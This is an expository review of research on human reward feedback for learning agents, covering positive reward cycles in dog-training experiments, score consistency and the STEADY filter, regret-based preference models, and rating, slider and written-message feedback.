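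### Other explanations for the cycles

These experiments are strong evidence that people do not design their rewards for a far-sighted reward maximiser. They are weaker evidence that people intend their rewards as signals, because a person could create a cycle for other reasons.

People may want to give incentives but be bad at designing them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning, who presumably mean their rewards as incentives, often create positive reward cycles by mistake. The first experiment made such mistakes likely because every move came from a new dog and no move began where the last had ended, so participants never saw a loop.

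The live experiments only partly answer this objection. People could see the learner pacing up and down, but they had at most 100 steps to work out why, and nobody explained how it learned. Someone who sees a dog hesitate near the door may decide that it needs more encouragement. That would explain the higher rewards close to the house without assuming that people use rewards as signals.

People may also think of dogs as short-sighted. A learner with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next reward, so it would not repeat a cycle to collect later ones. In the doorstep example, going back and forth is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 0.82. An owner who thinks dogs are short-sighted could therefore use rewards purely as incentives and see nothing wrong with the loop.

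The researchers anticipated this explanation and asked participants whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Of the 39 participants, 35 said it would. If we take the slider values literally, that answer implies a discount factor above about 0.79. But people may think a dog would enjoy the sequence on balance and still doubt that it would walk into a garden and accept two scoldings to get praise later.

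Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, varied the discount factor directly. They recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at one end. Each dog started next to the door and had to learn to go home from every tile, so its teacher first had to lead it away from the door and then teach it the opposite. People succeeded with 47–51% of dogs that had a discount factor of 0, 35–37% at 0.45 and 22–25% at 0.9. The ranges cover two versions of the display, both of which showed the dog's current preferences, so people struggled with far-sighted dogs even though they could see what the dogs had learned.

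These results support the idea that people expect a short-sighted learner. They also seem to contradict Ho and colleagues, because people succeeded with only 26–33% of the action-signalling dogs. However, the task put those dogs at a disadvantage. Teachers had to reverse their own lesson, which is easier with a dog that quickly forgets old feedback. Chuang and colleagues show that one of their two action-signalling learners is mathematically the same as a reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0, except that it averages all the feedback it has received for an action. The more successful short-sighted dog gave 90% of the weight to the latest feedback.

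The two accounts are hard to separate because a learner that treats each reward as a judgment of one action can behave exactly like a learner that acts only to get the next reward. Neither study establishes which kind of learner people have in mind.

Inattention is a less likely cause. Participants in the first experiment had to pass comprehension questions, and among those who trained the improving dog, ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Careless clicking also would not have produced such consistent loops.

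The researchers chose dogs because people know them well but are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated thinking. If anything, that choice should have encouraged people to use rewards as incentives. One of the live experiments replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and the results were similar. Nobody in these experiments taught a learner described as a robot or a computer program, so applying the findings to such agents requires other evidence.

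In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied people who trained computer agents and described the same trap, which they call "positive circuits". They attribute it to people's bias towards positive rewards. They also noticed that earlier systems for learning from human reward used unusually low discount factors, which protect an agent from cycles. With the factor of 0.75 from Sophie's Kitchen, the penalty for stepping back from the doorstep would need to exceed only 0.31, so the owner's original penalty of 0.5 would be enough. The drawback is that an agent with a low discount factor can't use rewards to plan for a distant goal.

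Knox and Stone found another remedy, letting the task continue after the agent succeeds. If entering the house takes the dog back to its starting tile, repeated success is worth 1.9 / 0.19 = 10, compared with 2.9 for going back and forth. The dog no longer gives up future rewards by going in. In several of their user studies, agents trained this way learned successfully with high discount factors. Problems returned when the agents updated their estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones.

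### When a number is already a message

The dog experiments suggest that scores need interpretation, as comments do, even though scores seem to measure reward directly. A reward of 1 for a step along the path might mean that the step was correct or that the path is allowed. Adding up the rewards relies on one interpretation, which is often wrong.

The two action-signalling learners in the live experiments differed only in their assumptions about what the teacher might want. One treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely. The other considered only 398 policies, those that make sense if each square is itself good, bad or neutral. People had less success training this second learner, because it tended at first to treat the path squares as goals, though Ho and colleagues report that it eventually learned the task as well as the other. The way a learner interprets feedback will therefore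 probably affect results with both numerical feedback and text.

A written comment can still carry much more information than a good-or-bad verdict. The four path squares before the house allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations of actions. A learner that starts out not knowing which combination is right may need six or more verdicts to identify it. The sentence "follow the path to the house" could identify it at once if the learner interpreted the sentence correctly. This advantage is an inference from the arithmetic, since nobody in these experiments wrote comments.

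A comment can also show what a reward was for. People who judged actions and people who judged squares both rewarded a dog for a correct step along the path, and the slider recorded no difference between them. A typed comment such as "good, you're heading for the house" or "good, you're off the flowers" would have given the learner some evidence of whether the person was judging the action or the square.

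## Ninety people score the same robot clips twice

An agent can learn from a score of 7 only if the person would give the same behaviour roughly a 7 another time. In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested whether people score this consistently by showing them 100 clips of a robot, then showing the same 100 clips again without saying they were repeats.

### A robot, a button and 200 clips

The robot had to press a green button with its arm. Each action moved its gripper about 4 or 5 centimetres left, right, backward, forward or down. The researchers chose an easy task so that confusion about the goal would not cause inconsistent answers. They recorded six attempts by a partly trained Q-learning agent, three of them successful, and cut the recordings into three-second clips, each showing one action.

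Ninety workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged all 200 clips in order. Forty-five clicked "good" or "bad", and the other 45 picked a number from 0 to 10. The scale had no negative numbers because those would have encouraged people to sort their scores into good and bad.

In a pilot, three robotics experts did not notice that the clips repeated, but three people is a small sample. Any crowdworker who did notice could have tried to repeat their earlier answers, which would make self-agreement look too high. Inattentive workers would make it look too low, and the researchers screened workers only for a record of approved work.

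Using the scale took almost no more time than using two buttons. Sessions averaged 29 minutes 56 seconds with the scale and 29 minutes 22 seconds with the buttons.

### How often people agreed with themselves

People gave the same good-or-bad verdict both times on 76.3% of clips. They repeated their exact score on only 25.2%, but came within one point on 58.2% and within two points on 77.7%. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in consistency between verdicts and scores when they counted scores within two points as matching (p = 0.775).

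Allowing a gap also makes scores more likely to match by chance. With a two-point allowance, each score from 2 to 8 matches five scores, 1 and 9 each match four, and 0 and 10 each match three. In total, 49 of the 121 possible pairs count as matches, so people who answered at random, evenly across the scale, would agree with themselves 40% of the time. The last column of the table corrects these figures for chance in the same way kappa does.

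| | Observed self-agreement | Chance, if answers are spread evenly | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 0.18 |
| Score, within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 0.44 |
| Score, within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 0.63 |

After correcting for chance, scores within two points look slightly more consistent than verdicts, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that people spread their answers evenly. If people used only the scores from 5 to 10, chance would put 67% of pairs within two points, and the corrected figure for scores would fall to 0.33. If they called 70% of clips good, the figure for verdicts would fall only to 0.44. Yu and colleagues report that most people gave balanced feedback and some preferred high values, so the true figures probably lie between these cases. They did not calculate chance-corrected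 agreement for each person, which would have shown whether scores or verdicts were more consistent.

The two-point allowance also counts a 4 followed by a 6 as agreement, even though the person has moved from below the midpoint to above it. A more direct comparison would divide each person's scores into good and bad and check how often both scores for a clip fell in the same group.

Neither group was very reliable, considering how simple the task was. If each person had a settled opinion of every clip and clicked the wrong button at a constant rate, a self-agreement of 76.3% would imply an error on about 14% of clips. Among the scores, 22.3% changed by three points or more.

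### Standards drift within half an hour

Yu and colleagues found that 74 of the 90 people shifted between the two sessions, meaning that their average score changed by more than half a point on the scale or their share of "good" verdicts changed by more than five percentage points. Of those 74 people, 48 became more generous. The researchers suggest that people expected the robot to do well on such a simple task.

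A stricter test compared all of each person's answers in the first session with all their answers in the second. It found a significant change for 15 of the 45 people giving verdicts and 27 of the 45 giving scores. Part of that gap may come from the test itself, because a small change in someone's standards is easier to detect in 100 scores than in 100 verdicts. A person who becomes slightly more lenient can raise many scores by a point while changing few verdicts from bad to good.

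Drift also explains some of the low exact agreement. Someone who adds one point to every score in the second session never repeats a score exactly but still ranks the clips in the same order, so the change would not affect an agent that learns only from the order.

Reminding people of their earlier standards might make their scores more consistent. The scoring interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four attempts that the person has already scored, chosen for their similarity to the new one, and lets the person revise the old scores. A handful of users trained a good policy with about 300 scores, but there were too few users to show whether the reminders made scores more consistent.

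### Strict raters, generous raters and different rules

Participants disagreed with each other even more than with their own earlier answers. Yu and colleagues compared each participant with the other 44 in the same group. The answers differed significantly in 58.1% of pairs giving verdicts and 84.4% of pairs giving scores.

Those percentages measure differences in how people used the buttons or the scale, and are little help in judging whether people disagreed over which actions were better. Suppose the robot moves towards the button, then sideways, then away from it. A strict rater gives 6, 4 and 2, and a generous one gives 9, 7 and 5. Their averages are three points apart, but they put the moves in the same order. A third rater who gives 2, 4 and 6 reverses that order but has the same average as the strict rater. The test ignores which score belongs to which clip, so it would find no difference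 between the strict rater and the third.

A difference in averages can mislead an agent even when two raters leave the same gaps between actions. A programmer might subtract 5 from every score so that low scores become negative rewards. The strict rater's scores become 1, −1 and −3, while the generous rater's become 4, 2 and 0. If the agent's estimates start at 0, the generous rater's agent will prefer moving sideways, which has earned 2, to any better action it has not yet tried.

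Other differences between people do change the order. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the only three cards on the table for which each feature, such as colour or shape, was either the same on all three or different on all three. The researchers fixed its moves in advance, so everybody scored the same mistakes.

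Everybody gave partial credit for failed attempts, but on different grounds. For nine people, the score depended only on how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution. For seven, it depended only on how many features followed the rule, and for the other 20, it depended on both. If the robot picked two cards from the solution and a third that spoiled every feature, someone counting cards would score it well and someone counting features would score it badly. People followed their own rules fairly closely, and a simple formula with those two counts explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores on average.

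Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's formula to label millions of simulated boards and trained a separate program on each set of labels. Depending on the formula, the programs found the right cards on 3.2% to 100% of new boards. Inconsistency can't explain the failures, because each formula always gave the same choice the same score. A more likely reason is that a program can count matching features by looking at the three chosen cards, but must solve the whole board to count how many of them belong to the solution. So an agent may fail to learn from someone's scores even when that person scores consistently. Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference to how well a person's formula worked, but with 36 people, the study could detect only a fairly large effect.

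### Do scores match what a learning program needs?

Yu and colleagues also compared the feedback with three quantities that learning programs estimate from it. They calculated these quantities from the robot's true reward, which was small for moving towards the button and 10 points for pressing it. The formulas use Q(s, a), the action value from Q-learning, and V(s), the expected return from state s under the agent's usual policy.

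- Normalised value, for a method called TAMER: Q(s, a) divided by the sum of Q over all the actions available in that state.
- Action rank, for Policy Shaping: the action's place in the order, from 0 for the worst to 4 for the best of the five.
- Advantage, for a method called COACH: Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose the five actions have values of 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the agent always picks the best. The action worth 5 has a normalised value of 5/20 = 0.25, a rank of 3 and an advantage of 5 − 8 = −3.

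The researchers expected scores to follow these quantities less closely than verdicts did. They used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two lists, and found no significant difference between the groups for normalised value (p = 0.97), action rank (p = 0.75) or advantage (p = 0.81). They think this suggests scores are as good as verdicts.

That conclusion is too strong. With 45 people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage for either kind of feedback. To show that the two are equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the data ruled it out. They also used a correlation based on order, which ignores how much better one action is than another, and capturing that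 information is the main advantage claimed for scores.

### How STEADY rescales a score

Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to address these problems. It sorts a person's scores into a positive group and a negative group and works out what each new score means for that person.

1. The filter starts with the person's first 20 scores. Those above the average go into the positive group and the rest into the negative group.
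2. When a new score arrives, the filter tries it in each group and keeps whichever arrangement leaves the groups further apart. It measures this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other. If the groups don't overlap, this is just the difference between their averages.
3. The filter gives the score a weight, called its confidence degree, according to where it falls in its group. A score on the far side of its group's average from the other group gets a weight above 1, and a score on the near side gets a smaller one.
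4. If the new score is within three standard deviations of both groups, the filter swaps the lowest positive score with the highest negative one to pull the groups apart. It makes an exception for scores at the extremes.
5. The learning program receives the weight, with a plus or minus sign for the group, in place of the original score.

A strict rater might have given positive scores of 7, 8 and 9 and negative scores of 2, 3 and 4. Adding a new 7 to the positive group would leave the two groups' averages 4.75 apart, while adding it to the negative group would leave them 4 apart. The first gap is wider, so the filter counts the 7 as praise. For a generous rater with positive scores of 9, 9 and 10 and negative scores of 6, 7 and 7, the gaps would be about 2.1 and 2.6, so the same 7 counts as criticism.

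The weights are less convincing. For a score on the near side, the published formula is

weight = 1 − (share of the group between the two averages) + (share of the group between its own average and the score)

Suppose half of the positive scores lie between the two averages, 20% lie between 7 and the positive average of 8, and 40% lie between 6 and 8. A 7 then gets a weight of 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and a 6 gets 0.9. But the 6 is closer to the negative group, and we should be less confident in it, so the formula may contain a sign error.

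To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on filtered scores earned 4.22 points more on average than agents trained on good-or-bad verdicts (p < 0.0003), and 5.12 more than agents trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted. Other agents were trained on scores that a simpler rule converted to verdicts using a cutoff. The filtered-score agents beat them by 4.99 points when the cutoff was 5 and by 6.07 when it was the average of recent scores.

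From these figures, raw scores did about 0.9 points worse than verdicts. The scale helped only after the filter had processed the scores. The researchers did not test the filter's positive and negative labels without the weights, so it is hard to say which part mattered. The gain could come from finding each person's own boundary between good and bad rather than from extra information about intensity. Yu and colleagues also developed and tested the filter on the same feedback, from a single task. They expect it to work on harder tasks, but trying it with new people and a new robot would be a better test.

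### A clearer question brings people closer together

Some of the disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked rather than the scale. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed people recordings of a robot making tea. One group of 18 scored the robot's performance from 0 to 100, and another group of 18 used the same scale to score how much of the task was complete.

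In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it. At the last step, people gave its performance an average of 91 and its progress an average of 23. The performance scores make sense as judgements of the latest movement, but an agent learning from them would treat the failed attempt to make tea as a success.

Progress ratings also varied less between people than performance ratings did in all four recordings with a mistake. The difference was statistically significant in two of them and narrowly missed significance in the other two. In the recording with the dropped cup, the average standard deviation was 15.6 for progress and 28.3 for performance. Progress has fixed endpoints that everyone can see, whereas people have to decide for themselves what a performance of 60 looks like.

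A small comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gave a similar result. Two of its authors rated clips of simulated robots, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for whether the robot completed the task but only 0.54 for whether it moved naturally. Correlation doesn't change if one rater scores every clip lower by the same amount, so the 0.54 reflects real disagreement about the clips. But the two raters designed the study together, so they may agree more than strangers would.

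### Eight people choose their own scales

In a study of human ratings, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) let eight people, most with a background in computing, decide how many scores to use. Seven rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged robot learning to hop. They could replay clips, skip any they were unsure about, and add a new lowest score if they saw something worse than before. They used between 4 and 12 different scores, and some people gave a particular score to only one clip.

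People often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. The researchers think this is because people care about things the simulator's reward leaves out. That is plausible, because the instructions told participants to prefer slow, controlled arm movements and to value staying near the target. But inconsistent scoring would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues could tell a person's changes of mind from their preferences because they showed people the same clip twice, which this study doesn't describe doing.

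The learning method in this study uses only the order of one person's ratings. It picks one clip from each rating level, ranks them by the returns its reward model predicts, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's predicted rank and its rating. If three clips are rated 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67. A strict rater and a generous one who put the clips into the same groups would therefore train the same reward model.

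The method also tolerates random errors. If a person's rating c for a clip varies around an average μ, the expected penalty for a predicted rank R is

(R − μ)² + variance of c

The model can't change the variance in the ratings, so its best prediction is the average rating. Occasional rating mistakes do little harm as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. A consistent mistake, such as always rewarding fast and unstable movements, would still teach the agent the wrong behavior.

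In both tasks, agents trained this way on human ratings earned significantly more than agents trained with an older method that assigns each rating a fixed range of returns. For the hopping robot, the new method averaged 1,410 and the older one 724. In a separate simulation, the researchers moved a share of the ratings up or down by one level. The new method did about as well with 80% of ratings moved as the older one did with 10%. But people can make larger errors. In the button experiment, more than a fifth of repeated scores changed by at least three points on the 11-point scale.

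## Choosing the better of two behaviours

People who can't score consistently may still know which of two clips is better. A choice needs no scale, so strict and generous judges can give the same answer. The learning program still has to assume something about what the judges compared. Suppose one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another shows a car swerving away from a wall with only a scrape. The first car is undamaged when its clip ends, but most people would probably choose the second clip.

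Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this pair in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) to argue that people judge more than what happens within a clip. They compare two formulas for predicting people's choices between trajectory segments, short runs of steps cut from longer attempts.

### Summed reward and regret

Researchers usually assume that people compare the total reward in each segment. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses ΣA and ΣB, the sums of the rewards in segments A and B, as the two returns.

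Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible:

regret(A) = V\*(start) − [ΣA + V\*(end)]

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

Here V\*(start) and V\*(end) are the highest returns the agent could earn from the states where the segment begins and ends. A segment with no mistakes has a regret of 0.

This version works when the result of every action is certain. When results depend on chance, the researchers add up V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. Buying a winning lottery ticket gives a high summed reward, but it still adds regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

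The formulas can predict opposite choices. Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each ordinary move scores −1 and the move that reaches the destination scores 50, so the best possible return is 50 − 4 = 46. A square next to the van, one move further from the destination, holds a coin worth 1. Driving onto that square therefore scores 0, and the coin stays there afterwards. In segment A, the van makes three moves towards the destination. In segment B, it drives onto the coin, off it and back on.

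| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −3 | −1 |
| Best return still available at the end | 49 | 45 |
| Regret | 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 | 46 − (−1 + 45) = 2 |

The summed-reward formula predicts that people choose B 88% of the time, while the regret formula predicts that they choose A 88% of the time. The formulas always agree when two segments start in the same place and both finish the task, because the starting values cancel and no more reward can be earned after the task is finished. So they would make the same prediction for the two routes across the room with the wet carpet.

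### Fifty people judge a delivery van

Knox and colleagues used a task in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move on a brick road cost 2, a roadblock cost an extra 1, and hitting a sheep cost 50 and ended the attempt. The researchers described the rewards as dollars and had people drive the van themselves before judging its driving. They designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route. This makes the task a demanding test for a formula based on the best possible behaviour.

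The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the data from 50. They removed 58 people who scored poorly on a quiz about the task and another 35 who at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The results therefore describe people who understood the task, and both formulas would probably fit an unfiltered group less well.

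The 50 people gave 1,812 usable answers. The regret formula predicted them better, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip. This means that regret gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 56%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for the coin flip. These probabilities are low partly because the analysis counted "same" as half a choice for each segment, and no formula can predict such an answer better than a coin flip. The researchers had also picked many pairs on which the two formulas disagreed, to make the formulas easier to tell apart, so the gap between them might be smaller for ordinary pairs.

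When the researchers let the three parts of regret carry different weights, the typical probability rose to 58%. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward within the segment, the value of the end state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start state only 0.53. People apparently considered what the van had earned and where it ended up, but only partly allowed for how good its starting position was.

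The people choosing between two behaviours were interested in where the van ended up. This resembles the dog experiments, where people rewarded steps in the right direction without working out how the rewards would add up. However, the dog trainers gave scores, so we are inferring the similarity from separate studies.

### What the formula changes for the agent

Knox and colleagues then used each formula to learn reward functions from the same choices and measured how well the resulting policies drove the van. A score of 0 is equivalent to random driving, and 1 is the best possible. With the first 1,437 choices, the regret formula produced a policy that scored 0.999, while summed reward produced one that scored −12.7.

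The summed-reward formula failed because anything common to both segments cancels out. If both have three moves, adding a bonus of 2 for every move doesn't change the predictions, but it turns a penalty of 1 per move into a reward of 1. The van then earns the most reward by driving around for ever without delivering anything.

To help the summed-reward formula, the researchers collected more choices, including pairs in which one segment ended early. With all 1,812 choices, both formulas produced near-optimal driving. When the researchers divided the choices into smaller sets, the regret formula did significantly better with sets of about 36 to 362 choices, but not with sets of 18. They also tested the learned reward functions on 100 new maps with the same rewards and found no significant difference between the formulas at any set size.

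The regret formula's advantage is narrower for learning than for prediction. It needed fewer choices on the original map and did not depend on specially selected pairs, but it is slower to use. V\* depends on the reward function, which the computer is still trying to learn, so the computer has to estimate the best possible behaviour again whenever its guess about the reward function changes. The researchers approximated this with a set of policies prepared in advance.

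In simulations, the regret formula worked poorly when choices followed summed reward, more so than the summed-reward formula did when choices followed regret. The researchers worry less about this with people, whose choices lie closer to regret. The distinction matters much less for chatbots, where people usually compare single answers.

### Changing how people choose

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), kept the formula fixed and tried to make people's choices fit it. They taught all participants the same rewards, then changed what they saw, how they were trained or which question they answered.

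In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each segment's summed reward or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. Displaying these numbers is impossible in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function that the agent is supposed to learn. In the training experiment, people instead learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. Another version trained people on the delivery van and then had them judge a spaceship with different rewards. The last two experiments changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with one that favoured a particular formula.

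The table shows how often people chose the segment that the target formula ranked higher.

| Change | Target formula | People (changed group, control group) | Match in control group | Match after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Summed reward | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Summed reward | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
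| Training, then a new task | Summed reward | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Summed reward | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| The same question, on a map with chance events | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?", on that map | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |

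On the map with chance events, tunnels sent the van to a random exit. Change in expected return is the version of regret that includes luck, so it favours a segment that turned out well even if the decision was poor.

Showing the number had a large effect for both formulas. Training changed choices significantly for both formulas when people stayed with the van, but only for summed reward when they moved to the spaceship. The question about immediate outcomes also had a significant effect, while the other differences in the table were not statistically significant. The question about where people would prefer to start moved choices significantly towards regret, as measured by log loss, instead of towards its target, which suggests that the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

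The significance tests treated each choice as a separate observation, although in most of these experiments only nine or ten people made all the choices in a group. One unusually careful or careless person could change a group's result a lot, so the effects are less certain than the p-values imply. The rises of about 20 points or more are still hard to attribute to chance, especially since they appeared in three experiments.

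In all four control groups that judged segments without chance events, people's choices matched regret more often than summed reward. This supports the earlier finding, although the research teams overlap and three of the four groups judged the same delivery task. Even when people were asked about immediate outcomes, their choices matched summed reward only 65.2% of the time, while their control group's choices matched regret 69.9% of the time without prompting.

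### More reliable, or only more convenient?

A closer match between people's choices and a formula does not show that people became more reliable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not measure whether people repeated their choices when shown the same pair again, or whether different people agreed about the same pair. Training probably made choices more repeatable, since people who follow a fixed calculation are less likely to change their answers, but they can follow it consistently and still disagree with the result.

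After the training experiment, the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 for people trained on summed reward and 6.3 for those trained on regret. These ratings suggest that people trained on summed reward learned to give answers that suited the algorithm but that they often thought were wrong. Training on regret seems closer to helping people apply a standard they already accept.

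However, applying that standard by calculation is tiring. When people moved from the van task to the spaceship task, those trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on summed reward (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to calculate the quantity (4.6 against 6.0, where 7 is very good). The researchers think fatigue explains why regret training had no effect on the new task. The control group for regret training also started at 72.9%, which left less room for improvement.

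A closer match between people's choices and the target formula didn't always help the agent either. Training people on summed reward raised the match from 53.7% to 75.5%, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to near-optimal driving less often than the control group's did. The researchers attribute this to the lack of pairs in which one segment ends early, and results improved when they added 50 artificial choices between such pairs. Most of the other changes appeared to help learning, but the researchers judged this from graphs without a statistical test. In two cases, learning improved even though the match was no better than before, which chance could easily explain with nine or ten people per group.

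Some of the benefit may also come from people understanding the task better. The researchers replaced anyone who failed the quiz or preferred hitting a sheep, and in the training experiment they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. They argue that a group that had merely understood the rewards better would have fitted both formulas best, and no group did, so better understanding can't be the whole explanation.

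For summed reward, the evidence points mainly to convenience. For regret, training may have made people's answers more faithful to their own standard, but it would take a repeated-choice test like the one in the button experiment to show that they also became more reliable. In the tea-making study, by contrast, asking about progress instead of performance brought different people's scores closer together without teaching them a formula.

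### Rating one clip or comparing two

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of single segments of behaviour with choices between two segments. People found rating less demanding, discouraging and frustrating than choosing. Agents could also learn better from people's ratings than from their choices, but they used a different learning formula for each, so the difference can't be attributed to the people alone.

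Their method adjusts for how strict or generous a rater is. It sorts the segments by the return the current reward model predicts, then sets the boundaries between rating levels so that each level holds as many segments as the person put there. If someone rates ten segments and calls two "bad", five "OK" and three "good", the two lowest predicted returns fall into the "bad" range. A stricter person who calls six "bad" gets a wider "bad" range.

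The method then estimates the probability of each rating. With returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that a segment with return R gets a particular rating is proportional to

exp(−k × (R − lower boundary) × (R − upper boundary))

where k reflects how consistently the person rates. Suppose "bad" runs from 0 to 0.4, "OK" from 0.4 to 0.7 and "good" from 0.7 to 1. For a return of 0.5 and k = 10, the formula gives a 56% chance of "OK", 28% of "bad" and 17% of "good". Learning adjusts the reward model to make the ratings that people actually gave more probable. The boundaries can absorb a constant difference between raters, but they apply to a person's whole set of ratings. They offer no protection against someone whose standards drift during a session, as most people's did in the button experiment.

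White and colleagues also tested the method with simulated teachers, running each setting ten times. For a simulated walking robot, with 1,000 questions, ratings on five or six levels beat choices. For a four-legged robot, with 2,000 questions, ratings on two or three levels beat choices, but adding more levels made performance worse. The researchers suspect that the evenly spaced boundaries they gave the simulated teachers caused this. More levels may therefore hurt performance even when the rater makes no mistakes.

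Comparing the two methods by number of questions slightly understates the advantage of ratings, because each choice involves watching two segments. A person answering 1,000 questions would watch 1,000 segments to rate them and 2,000 to compare them. The extra viewing could also explain why people found rating less demanding, though comparing helps by giving them a second segment to judge against.

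### How much better?

People can also give a number when they compare two behaviours, to show how strongly they prefer one. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to compare two paths for a robot serving a drink. The middle meant no preference, and either end meant a strong preference for one path.

A slider answer can give the agent more information than a choice, as the wet-carpet example shows. Route A returns 4, and route B returns 6 − c, where c is the unknown penalty for driving over the carpet. If a person chooses A, the agent learns only that c is greater than 2. Suppose instead that the person uses a slider, where a full movement stands for a difference of 6 points, and moves it halfway towards A. The difference is then 3 points, so 4 − (6 − c) = 3 and c = 5. The researchers prove that when people make no mistakes, the worst-case error from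 slider answers is never larger than the worst-case error from choices about the same pairs.

Real people make errors, and the agent doesn't know in advance what a full slider movement means to them. Some people move the slider to the end for a modest preference, while others save that for extreme cases. The method estimates this habit along with the reward function and allows for random variation in where people place the slider. If the same person moved it 40% of the way one day and 70% the next, the estimated penalty would change from 4.4 to 6.2. A plain choice would have been A both times, so choices can be more consistent than slider answers simply because they record less information.

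The slider still improved learning in two user studies with a real robot, so the extra information apparently outweighed the extra variation. People found plain choices slightly easier than the slider, and in another study they found ratings less demanding than choices. Both findings can be true, because people using the slider compare two paths and then judge the size of the difference, whereas people giving a rating judge only one segment. The slider and rating findings come from studies with different tasks and people, so together they can't show which part of the work people minded.

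### What a choice leaves out

Suppose a delivery van has to turn right at a junction and then go round a roadblock. In the first clip, it turns right but drives through the roadblock. In the second, it turns left and steers round a roadblock on that road. A person chooses the first clip because in the second the van is heading away from its destination.

The choice doesn't record why the person preferred that clip. If the reward model starts with neutral scores for turns and roadblocks, its first adjustment will raise the value of everything more common in the chosen clip, including driving through a roadblock. Later pairs could correct this, but only if some of them show a turn or a roadblock without the other.

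The person also knows a better route for the van, but neither clip shows it. A slider could record that the chosen clip was only slightly better, and low ratings could show that both were poor. None of these answers would tell the agent what to do instead. The person could have told it by typing "Turn right, but go round the roadblock."

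## Free written messages to a learner collecting objects

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, a 2021 conference paper first released in 2020, Sumers and four colleagues let teachers send unrestricted chat messages to a learner, who was another person playing a simple game. Most teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done, or described which objects were valuable, and few gave directions. The researchers then built programs that turn such messages into reward estimates, and the best program scored almost as well as the human learners.

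### Ten rounds of collecting shapes

The researchers recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and put them in 104 pairs. The learner in each pair steered a robot around the screen with the arrow keys and collected coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher watched and could see what every object was worth, while the learner saw only the shapes and colours.

In each round, the learner had eight seconds to move, enough to reach one of the four corners. Each corner held five objects, and the learner could take any number of them, so there were 4 × 31 = 124 possible collections. The teacher then had unlimited time to send messages before the next round began with 20 new objects. Each pair played ten rounds, and each person could earn a bonus of up to $1, depending on the learner's score.

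An object's colour showed whether it was good or bad, and its shape showed how good or bad. For one pair, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. There were 36 ways of matching colours and shapes to values, but the hidden values and their positions were the same for every pair, so the researchers could compare pairs fairly. They also knew the correct reward for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape.

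### Praise, directions and descriptions

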